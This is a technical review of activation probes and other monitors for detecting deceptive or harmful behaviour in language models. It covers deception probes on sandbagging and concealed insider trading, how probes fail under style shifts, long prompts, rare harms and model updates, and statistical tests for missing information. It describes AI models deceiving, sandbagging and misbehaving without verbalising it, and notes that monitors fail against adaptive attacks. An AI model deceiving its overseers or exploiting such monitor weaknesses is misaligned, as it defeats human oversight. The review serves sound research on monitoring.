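In the best-known experiment on deception probes, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on activations of Llama-3.3-70B in 2025, using simple examples of honest and dishonest statements. They tested the probes on more realistic transcripts in which the model concealed insider trading, deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging), or lied while playing a role. The probes' AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999.

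Given only the transcripts, GPT-4o performed about as well as the probe. The probe's scores were far lower on ordinary requests, so it may partly detect text about deception, whether or not the model is deceiving anyone.

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim measure how much a monitor that reads text improves when it also receives a probe's score for each token. They call the improvements from existing deception probes "weak but encouraging".

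The size of such a boost depends on the text monitor. Kumar reports a boost of 0.44 for the smallest Gemma model and 0.52 for the largest. The probes scored about 1 at every size, and the boost grew because the text monitor, a word-frequency classifier, fell from 0.56 to 0.48, which is around chance. Kumar nevertheless takes the increase as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text.

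The comparison also seems to have been unequal. The word-frequency classifier was presumably given only the replies, while the activations also depended on the system prompt. The honest and dishonest conditions differed only in that prompt, so a classifier given it would almost certainly have told them apart. The whole boost could therefore come from the difference in inputs.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used stronger baselines. They wrote families of four physics problems that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A family counted as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats. They then tried to predict which of 135 families were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B.

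| Predictor | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe at the best layer | 0.760 |
| Classifier on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the problem | 0.651 |
| Language model asked to judge | 0.480 |

The probe scores 0.11 higher than the word-frequency classifier and 0.033 higher than the entropy classifier. The 95% interval for the second difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141. Based on the width of that interval, a test would need roughly 2,900 families to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.033.

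None of these predictors is close to the best possible predictor from the text, because anyone with the weights, the correct answer and all four versions could run the model and compute the label exactly, for an AUC of 1. The probe's practical advantage would be speed, since a probe that read only one of the four versions still scored 0.747.

### Signals beyond the model's confidence

Carmichael directly examined the overlap with output confidence. For every token in a set of Wikipedia articles, Carmichael recorded the probe's score, the length of the activation vector, the model's confidence (the highest probability it gave to any token), and the model's loss (−log of the probability it gave to the actual next token).

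A partial correlation removes the influence of such measurements. Carmichael converted every quantity to ranks, used linear regression to predict the score and the loss from the controls, and correlated what the regressions left unexplained. With a single control z, this is

ρ(score, loss | z) = (ρ_sl − ρ_sz·ρ_lz) / √((1 − ρ_sz²)(1 − ρ_lz²)),

where s is the score and l the loss. On the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell as follows:

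| Controls | Correlation between score and loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.549 |
| Confidence | 0.283 |
| Confidence and activation length | 0.282 |
| Those two and the entropy of the output probabilities | 0.196 |

Across 13 models from six families, controlling for confidence and activation length removed 58% of the raw correlation on average. The probe had detected confidence, which is linearly encoded in the activations but which an operator can also read from the output probabilities without a probe. In GPT-2, also controlling for a small network's predictions from the last layer left a correlation of 0.099, so the middle layers held a little information that this network did not extract from the last layer.

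The highest possible correlation is unknown, but it is well below 1 because the next token is partly random. It also depends on how good the model's predictions are. If the output probabilities were exactly right, they alone would determine the distribution of the loss, and someone who knew all of them would gain nothing from the activations. A low correlation after the controls can therefore mean that the model's output already contains everything useful that the model has computed.

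Carmichael worries more about low values, because a monitor then has no independent way to catch confident errors. The evidence comes mainly from Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same data with the same general recipe. After controlling for confidence and activation length, the correlations were 0.10 to 0.11 for three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and 0.21 to 0.38 for six other configurations.

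Several of Carmichael's tests help determine whether the signal is missing from the low-scoring models or only hard to read. No single layer gave a much higher score. Tuned small networks raised the score from 0.126 to 0.139 on one model and from 0.129 to 0.172 on another, both still below the other configurations. The larger model had scored 0.314 early in training, so it could represent the signal but later lost it.

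This makes a purely nonlinear signal unlikely, at least for networks of that size. But every probe read one token at one layer, and a network can spread information over several layers, as the small transformer trained on exclusive-or did. The training text also affected the scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained on general web text scored −0.029, while one trained on Wikipedia articles scored about 0.25.

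Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal survives. The Pythia data fit this, but no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effects of layer count and head count can't be separated. Across families, architecture is clearly not the only cause, since Mistral 7B scored 0.313 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093 despite their similar overall design.

Carmichael also applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to other tasks, including question answering. When the probes flagged 20% of cases, they caught errors that confidence had missed. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, these made up 11–13% of all errors. Random flagging could catch a similar share. If confidence catches 40% of errors, a monitor that flags 20% of cases at random will catch 20% of the other 60%, or 12% of all errors.

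### When the model does not describe its behaviour

The most worrying case for safety is a model that misbehaves without putting it into words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* covers probes for three behaviours: sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Removing tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also included models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it.

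| Behaviour | AUC with the textual evidence | AUC on models that never mention the behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

A score of 0.51 is a null result, and these numbers have several possible explanations. The activations may contain no information that distinguishes sandbagging, or they may contain it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The probe may also have learned to detect words about sandbagging, and so failed once those words were gone.

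A model trained to do badly on every question may not need an internal marker for sandbagging, because training could have damaged the way it computes answers. But a model that does badly on some questions and answers others as well as it can must have some difference in its activations that causes the different behaviour. If a probe fails on the second kind of model, the more likely causes are the probe's form, its training data or where in the model it reads activations.

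### Drops that retraining can explain

Kumar ran an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations for another drop in probe performance, which occurs when the style of the answers changes. The models answered honestly or falsely in eight styles, including pirate speech, formal academic prose and sarcasm. Probes trained only on ordinary answers did much worse on the new styles, and for the largest model they fell to chance. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUC on the other four was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

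The activations had always contained a signal that a linear probe could read, but the original probes had relied on features of ordinary answers that did not carry over to the new styles.

Kumar also tested whether probes transfer between kinds of deception. One dataset had the instructed lies described above, one had lies told while playing a character, and one had answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. For the largest model, the AUCs were:

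| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for the test data, the average changed by only −0.03, so reading from the wrong layer does not explain the low values. Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception occupy separate regions of activation space.

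That fits the values near 0.5, since a probe for an unrelated direction should score at chance, but it doesn't fit 0.15. A value of 0.15 means the probe ranked the honest case above the deceptive one in 85% of pairs, so its score was strongly but inversely related to the label. A likely cause is a feature present in both datasets, such as answer length or format, that correlates with deception in one and with honesty in the other.

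A 2026 replication with smaller models found the same reversal. It passed Apollo Research's transcripts through five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained a probe on each dataset. The average AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out cases from the same dataset, but 0.47 across datasets. Probes trained on role-play had AUCs between 0.16 and 0.27 on sandbagging in all five models. The role-play transcripts are free-form dialogues and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format could again be responsible.

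Within the sandbagging dataset, probes scored 0.99 or higher on every model, even at 1 billion parameters. A different model, Llama-3.3-70B, had written the answers in this dataset. Since the small models were only processing those answers and had no deceptive plan of their own, their probes must have detected something in the text.

Sometimes a probe scores at chance because it was built to predict a different label. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong result inserted at an earlier step. Linear probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUC above 0.98. The same probe scores had an AUC of only 0.47 to 0.53 for predicting which corrupted problems would lead the model to a wrong final answer that it had avoided on the clean version.

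Goel and colleagues describe this as a gap between what a model has encoded and what it does. But every case in the second test was corrupted, so a probe for corruption had little basis for ranking one above another. The researchers did not train a probe to predict failure, so the activations could still contain information about it. The test was also small, because only problems that a model solved without the error could count as failures, and the ordinary models solved just 23–31% of the problems when the error was absent.

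### What the label "deceptive" refers to

All these experiments assume that the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to evaluate such a detector. They are worried about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. A poker player's bluff is strategic because the player is thinking about what the opponent will believe, whereas an opossum that plays dead creates a false belief by instinct.

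Language models can produce both kinds of behaviour, and a transcript may not be enough to tell them apart. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so as a learned response, without aiming to mislead her. A model asked to play a liar may only be following instructions in a piece of fiction. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts the model's earlier statements may still be honest.

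Kumar's data show how much this matters. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer in spite of its instructions. Suppose a detector responded perfectly to false answers, and a fraction q of the "deceptive" cases were actually correct. It would rank the other cases properly and be reduced to guessing on that fraction, so its measured AUC would be

(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

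For q between 0.29 and 0.41, that value is between 0.80 and 0.86. Kumar's probes scored at least 0.998, which is too high for a detector of false answers. They must have responded to something that all the "deceptive" cases shared, whether or not the model lied. A direct check on two of the models found an AUC of at least 0.998 both when the model had lied and when it had answered correctly.

Kumar acknowledges that the probes might detect an intention to deceive, or might only detect that the system prompt told the model to deceive. An operator could learn the latter by reading the prompt. The test with different styles doesn't settle which of these the probes detect, because it also relied on instructed deception.

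The problem with labels also affects how to interpret poor transfer. If following an order to lie, acting a part and contradicting a belief involve different internal states, there is no reason to expect one direction to detect all three. A probe could then be optimal for one set of labels and useless for the others.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements the model itself treats as false, which avoids judging its motives but still requires knowing its beliefs. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models but perhaps not for future ones. They could also change the situation slightly and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a model stops giving a false answer once it learns that the listener already knows the truth, that is some evidence that it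 was trying to influence the listener's beliefs.

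## Monitors in deployment: changed inputs, rare events and false alarms

A probe that is the best possible monitor for its training data can still perform poorly in deployment. The best monitor ranks cases by the likelihood ratio L(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x), where P₁ and P₀ are the distributions of harmful and harmless cases, and both can change after training. If harmful cases become rarer but neither distribution changes, the ratio stays the same and the operator only has to move the threshold. If users start sending different kinds of harmless requests, P₀ changes, and so does the ratio.

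Suppose 60% of the attacks in the training data contain technical security terms, compared with 1% of harmless chats. Seeing these terms then multiplies the odds of an attack by 60. A security company becomes a customer, and 75% of its harmless requests contain the terms. If attacks contain them as often as before, the terms now multiply the odds for these users by 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, which makes them weak evidence that a request is harmless. More training data from the earlier users would not reveal this change.

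In other cases, the probability of harm given x stays the same, and only the frequency of each x changes. The best decision at each x is then unchanged, but a fitted probe may still fail because training does not ensure that it is accurate on activations that were rare or absent in the training data.

### Very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of them were trained only on short prompts. The researchers then tested them on prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

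| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

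The likelihood ratio explains why averaging failed. Treat tokens as independent, and let ℓ(hⱼ) be the likelihood ratio for token j. If every token of a short prompt belongs to the attack, the ratios multiply, so log L is the sum of log ℓ(hⱼ), and averaging token scores is the right approach. If the attack instead occupies one unknown position among n, all the other tokens cancel, and averaging over the possible positions gives

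L = (1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(hⱼ).

The largest terms dominate this sum, so a good monitor should rely on the highest-scoring passage. The best rule for long prompts therefore differs from the best rule for short ones, even when each token's activation means the same thing in both.

Attention probes have a similar weakness. Suppose a trained attention probe gives each of 20 informative tokens about 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Those 20 tokens receive 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 6% in a prompt of 900,000. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but one they tested missed 88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms.

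Taking the highest score also has a drawback, because a longer prompt has more chances of producing a high score by accident. The largest of 1,000 independent standard normal scores is about 3.2 on average, and the largest of 900,000 is about 4.8. Averaging scores within short windows before taking the highest one reduces this noise, which may be why the windowed probe raised far fewer false alarms than the moving average.

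The language model was the same in every test, and the windowed probe had seen no long prompts in training, so the token activations must have contained the information all along. The 99% miss rate is evidence only about the average over the whole prompt, where noise from the other tokens can hide the attack. Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, so its architecture was adequate, but this training took 22 times as much compute.

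No architecture solved the problem of detecting attacks that emerge over several turns of a conversation. The windowed probe missed 26% of these attacks and flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. The moving-average probe missed 5% but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, missed 14% and flagged 20%. The training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so these results can't establish whether the activations lack the information needed to detect such attacks.

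### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic had found the same weakness in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear probes on Claude 3 Sonnet to detect requests for help with biological weapons. A probe on the average activation did worse than a separate classifier that cost 0.6% as much to run as the monitored model. They then kept the trained weights but scored each token separately, updating a moving average

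Eₜ = ½sₜ + ½Eₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t, and used the highest value of Eₜ. The last three tokens supply seven-eighths of the weight, so a long harmless opening hardly matters. This probe performed between classifiers costing 2% and 9% as much as the monitored model. The weights had not changed, so all of the improvement came from how the probe combined its token scores.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, changed the training as well. Their probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing, but each training label applies to the whole exchange. Two exchanges might share a harmless opening and then diverge, with only one turning harmful. An ordinary loss would push the score for that opening towards 50%. They instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the loss at each position by

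wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score, before its conversion to a probability, and τ sets how concentrated the weights are. Positions that look harmless then have little influence on the loss. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange is heavily penalised, as it should be, since a single alarm would block the rest of the reply.

Averaging and weighting each improved detection, and using both worked best. The probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. These comparisons used a threshold that refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

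### Thirty-two examples from deployment

Labelled examples from the new setting can also repair a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, while the six test sets, which included medical notes and discussions of mental health, came from other sources.

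The best probes had an average AUC above 0.91 without any training on those sources. But a clue can become less reliable on new inputs. One probe wrongly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Adding 32 labelled examples from a test set's own source, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUC. With more examples, the probes overtook the best prompted language model. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained first on the synthetic conversations did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

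The language model and layer stayed the same, so the original probes had missed information that was in the activations. Some of the gain may come from cues specific to each source, which would not help elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the competing language models the same extra examples, so the experiment doesn't show that probes adapt better than those models do.

### When harm is rare

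McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. This is not surprising for an AUC a little above 0.9. With Gaussian scores of equal variance, a monitor's separation is s = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC), and at a false-positive rate f it catches

TPR = Φ(s − Φ⁻¹(1 − f)).

An AUC of 0.95 gives s = 2.33. The threshold for 1% false positives is also 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the monitor catches half of the harmful cases. This holds even for a monitor that uses all the information in its observation.

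The next table applies this monitor to a million cases, of which one in 10,000 is harmful.

| False-positive rate | Harmful cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 22 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 8% |

When harm is rare, most alarms can be false even if recall is high. If 100 of every million cases are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are correct. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of harm multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate. For half of the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate must fall to 0.009%, which requires an AUC of about 0.9998 if scores are Gaussian.

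An ordinary AUC gives little weight to low false-positive rates, so Anthropic's 2025 comparison measured the area only between rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

### Using a probe as the first stage

An operator can tolerate many false alarms if each one only triggers a more careful check. For example, the 10,089 alarms from the monitor with 90% recall could go to a second monitor that uses more compute and also has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If the two monitors' errors are independent, 81 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones remain, so 45% of the final alarms are correct. Overall recall falls to 81%, and the second monitor examines only 1% of the traffic.

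Anthropic's production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange with the all-layer probe and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. It combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, where its decisions didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The false-positive rate would be about 0.05% even if every flag was a mistake.

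Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported for the first version of the system. That figure is an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. In the newer paper's own comparison, the earlier kind of system refused 0.073% of production queries, and a two-stage system without probes refused 0.036%. The probe therefore doesn't explain most of the drop from 0.38%.

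Probes account for much of the production system's saving in compute. The system uses about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage system without probes, and a fortieth as much as running an earlier classifier on every exchange. An all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

Combining the two scores can also improve detection. If two monitors' scores are independent within each class, the best rule adds their log likelihood ratios. Two Gaussian monitors, each with an AUC of 0.95, would together catch 58% of harmful cases at 0.1% false positives, up from 22% for one alone. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would catch 34%. Anthropic found that the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that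 combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

Which cases to escalate depends on how common harmful cases are. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a larger model and averaged the two scores. The probe combined with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model run on 40% of the cases did as well as that model run alone on all of them. But half of their test cases were high-stakes, which puts the median score near the boundary between the classes. If only one case in 10,000 is harmful, the median case is an ordinary harmless one, and an operator should escalate the cases with the highest scores.

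Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe classified prompts that scored above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and those in between were sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### What counts as one false alarm

A false-positive rate has no practical meaning until the operator decides what it is a share of. Gao defines the alarm unit as the thing on which a false alarm costs something, such as a request, a task or an agent's whole run. An agent may take ten steps in one task, and the monitor may check each step. If each check has a false-positive rate p and the checks are independent, the rate for the task is

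1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and these alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty. If the false alarms always occur together, the chance stays at 5%. An operator can't determine which case applies from step-level data that doesn't record which steps belong to the same task.

Gao tested the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters malicious instructions in the data it reads. The agent attempted each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that task. One activation monitor had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. But with a threshold meant to allow false alarms on at most 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt.

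Monitors with similar AUCs can perform very differently at low false-positive rates. In a test on McKenzie and colleagues' data, a text monitor based on word patterns had an AUC of 0.940, and combining it with an activation monitor raised the AUC to 0.957. With a 5% false-positive budget, the text monitor alone caught 38% of high-stakes inputs, while the combination caught 64%. A better text monitor could in principle also catch 64%.

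### Certifying a threshold

A threshold set from a small sample of harmless units could easily be too low to keep false alarms below 5%, even if only 5% of the sample's scores exceed it. Gao applies a standard method that allows for this uncertainty.

The simplest version takes m independent harmless units and raises an alarm only when a new score exceeds the highest of theirs. For scores that vary continuously, let t be the score that exactly 5% of harmless units exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if all m scores fall below t, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. With 59 units, this is just under 5%. In general, to keep the false-positive rate below α with a probability of error of at most δ, the operator needs

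m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For δ = 5%, the minimum numbers are:

| False-positive budget | Harmless units needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers are enough to certify a threshold, but it may miss many harmful cases. The highest of 59 scores is usually a stricter threshold than the budget requires. At that threshold, the Gaussian monitor with an AUC of 0.95 would catch about half of harmful cases, compared with 75% at a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. With more data, the operator can safely choose a lower threshold. For a 5% budget, the operator can use the second-highest score with 100 units and the twelfth-highest with 372.

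No threshold is valid if there are too few calibration units. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 harmless ones, too few even for a 10% false-positive budget. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, and its false-positive rate was zero for that reason alone.

The method also assumes that deployment cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. On AgentDojo, Gao certified a threshold to keep false alarms within a 10% budget, but it produced them on 14 of 75 units, or 18.7%. If the distributions had matched, the chance of a result that bad would have been about 0.2%. The calibration and test sets came from the same benchmark and differed only in their tasks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns of a similar problem with jailbreak detectors, whose thresholds are often set using curated prompts that differ from what real users write. Results for a fixed probe also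 don't carry over to adversaries who adapt to it, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

### When the developer updates the model

A threshold can become invalid even if the users stay the same. Suppose an update to the language model raises every probe score by half a standard deviation. The order of the cases doesn't change, so neither does the AUC. But if the scores are Gaussian, a threshold that used to flag 1% of harmless cases now flags 3.4%.

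*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that, in updates developers had released for ordinary reasons, the false-positive rate at the old threshold moved while the AUC changed little. A check based on AUC missed most of the damaging updates. Running a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and estimating the false-positive rate at the deployed threshold caught most of them. A general test for distribution shift did too, but it also raised an alarm for about half of the harmless updates.

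## How to tell a weak probe from missing information

A probe that has never beaten chance is harder to diagnose than one that stopped working after an update, because the developer has no earlier success to compare it with. The probe may be too weak, or the activations may not contain the information.

A probe's success is easier to interpret than its failure. If a probe predicts a label on held-out cases, and controls rule out leaks between the training and test data, then the activations contain information about the label or about something that correlates with it. A failure shows only that this probe, trained on this data, didn't detect such information. To conclude that the information is absent, a researcher has to assume something about the form it would take if it were present.

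### Why data alone can't settle the question

The error of a given probe is easy to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on m test cases differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²), whatever the distribution. With 1,000 test cases, the chance of being off by more than five percentage points is at most about 1.3%. Since no probe can have a lower true error than the Bayes error, this measurement also gives an upper limit on the Bayes error. Proving that the information is missing requires a lower limit, and no method provides a useful one for every distribution.

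Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi prove this in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* by comparing two worlds. In both, the activation takes one of m equally likely values. In the first world, every case gets its label from a new coin toss, so the Bayes error is ½. In the second, one coin toss per value sets the label for every case with that value, so the Bayes error is 0. The two worlds look different only when a value repeats. If all n examples have different values, any method of estimating the Bayes error must treat the two worlds alike, so its errors in the two worlds add up to at least ½ and average at least ¼.

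With a billion possible values and 10,000 examples, the chance that no value repeats is 95%, so the average error is at least 0.24. Ignoring the data and always answering ¼ would give an error of 0.25. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers and rarely repeat exactly.

In this proof, the troublesome distribution depends on the number of examples. *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) shows that even for a fixed network, there is no guaranteed speed at which the estimate improves as the data grow. For any sequence of estimates and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the expected error of the estimate is at least aₙ for infinitely many sample sizes n. Some estimates converge to the Bayes error for every distribution, but we can't tell from the data alone when they are close.

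A guarantee requires a numerical limit on how fast the label's probability changes with the activation, such as a maximum slope. Assuming only that the probability varies smoothly isn't enough, because a smooth function can still change too fast to estimate from n examples. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) discusses two estimators that rely on such a limit, for the related problem of finding the smallest possible squared error. Assuming Gaussian classes with equal covariance also works, but the researcher has to supply either assumption.

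### Nearest-neighbour bounds

The best-known attempt to bound the Bayes error from both sides uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the closest training example. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart analysed it in 1967. Let p be the probability that a case with activation x is harmful. With unlimited data, the nearest example lies practically at x, so it is also harmful with probability p, and the two labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The Bayes-optimal monitor is wrong at x with probability r = min(p, 1 − p). Since 2r(1 − r) is a concave function of r, averaging over x gives

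R* ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*),

where R* is the Bayes error and R_NN is the error of the nearest-neighbour rule. Solving the second inequality for R* gives a lower limit:

R* ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)).

A nearest-neighbour error of 32% therefore means that the Bayes error is between 20% and 32%. If the nearest-neighbour error were 50%, the Bayes error would also be 50%, which would prove that the information is absent. Cover and Hart's proof required some conditions on the distribution. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) removed them. A vote among more neighbours gets closer to the Bayes error. With 101 neighbours and unlimited data, Devroye and colleagues' bound puts the error within about six percentage points of the Bayes error for every distribution.

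All of this assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility results. For a finite sample, *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a term to the upper bound, and in high dimensions the finite-sample error can be very large. For example, two Gaussian classes in 4,096 dimensions with unit noise and s = 4 have a Bayes error of 2.3%. Two activations from the same class are typically 90.5 apart, and two from different classes 90.6, but distances vary by about 1 from pair to pair. With 10,000 examples, the nearest neighbour has the wrong label roughly 40% of the time. Putting 40% into the formula gives a Bayes error of at least 28%, 12 times the true value. The difference of means has an error of 2.8% with the same examples.

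In d dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes about 2^d times as many examples. For d = 5 that is 32 times as many, so the bounds can still be useful when activations occupy only a few dimensions, as Hai and Li estimated for their template sentences.

### Nine tests

Researchers can rule out the likely causes of a failure one at a time. It makes sense to check the size of the test set first, because every later test compares scores measured on that set.

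| Test | Suggests a weak probe | Suggests missing information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Power of the test set | Useful scores lie within the margin of error | The margin excludes every useful score |
| 2. Learning curve | AUC rises with more examples | AUC stays near 0.5 |
| 3. More flexible probes | One of them scores higher | All stay near 0.5 |
| 4. Other layers, tokens and pooling | Another reading point works | None works |
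| 5. Planted signal | The procedure misses it | The procedure finds it |
| 6. Label noise | Annotators often disagree | Labels are reliable |
| 7. Text-only reader | It succeeds | It fails with the full input |
| 8. Fine-tuned upper layers | They succeed | They fail |
| 9. Intervention on activations | Behaviour changes | No conclusion |

A learning curve can separate estimation noise from other causes. While noise dominates, the AUC of a linear probe on Gaussian classes rises above ½ in proportion to √n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples should double the excess over ½. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because it may still rise with more data or a different training method. For example, if the label is the parity of ten coordinates, the curve stays flat until the training method finds those ten. Devroye and colleagues also prove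 that for every training method and every rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution with zero Bayes error on which the method's error falls no faster than that rate.

The third test tries linear probes, then quadratic ones, then small networks, with settings tuned for each. Trying many probes adds little statistical uncertainty. With 1,000 test cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured accuracy of one probe within 4.3 percentage points of its true accuracy. For 50 probes at once, the margin is 6.2 points.

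If a probe at another layer or token works, the network has the information, but the original vector may still lack it.

### Planting a signal

Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise to see how often it found a signal that wasn't there. Planting a signal measures the opposite mistake. The researcher takes the real activations, assigns labels at random and adds the same small vector δu to every activation labelled positive, where u is a direction of length 1 and δ is the size of the shift. If the noise is roughly Gaussian with covariance Σ, the planted separation is

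s = δ√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

and the best possible AUC is Φ(s/√2). The researcher then runs the whole procedure and compares its AUC with this known optimum. It's better to choose s first and work out δ from it, because a tiny shift is easy to detect in a direction where activations hardly vary.

If the real probe averages over tokens, the researcher should plant the signal in a few tokens before the averaging. Otherwise the test skips the averaging, which is the step most likely to lose the signal. Planting a shift tests only whether the probe can detect shifts. To test for an exclusive-or pattern, the researcher can move each activation along two directions, with matching signs for positive cases and opposite signs for negative ones.

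### Bad labels

Suppose the two classes are equally common and random mistakes flip a fraction ρ of the labels in each. A monitor with a true AUC of A then has a measured AUC of

½ + (1 − 2ρ)(A − ½).

With 20% of labels wrong, a perfect monitor appears to score 0.80. Its score would fall to 0.55 only if 45% of labels were wrong, so random label errors alone rarely explain a score near chance. When a fraction ρ of the training labels is wrong, a difference-of-means probe also needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples, or 2.8 times as many at ρ = 20%.

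With unlimited data, such mistakes do no lasting damage, because the best rule for the noisy labels is also the best rule for the true ones. This changes if mistakes are more common in one class. An exercise in Devroye and colleagues' book gives the limit. If a fraction p of negative cases and q of positive cases have the wrong label, with both below ½, the error of the rule learned from them is at most

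1 + 2|p − q| / (1 − 2·max(p, q))

times the Bayes error. For mistakes in 10% of one class and 30% of the other, the error can at most double.

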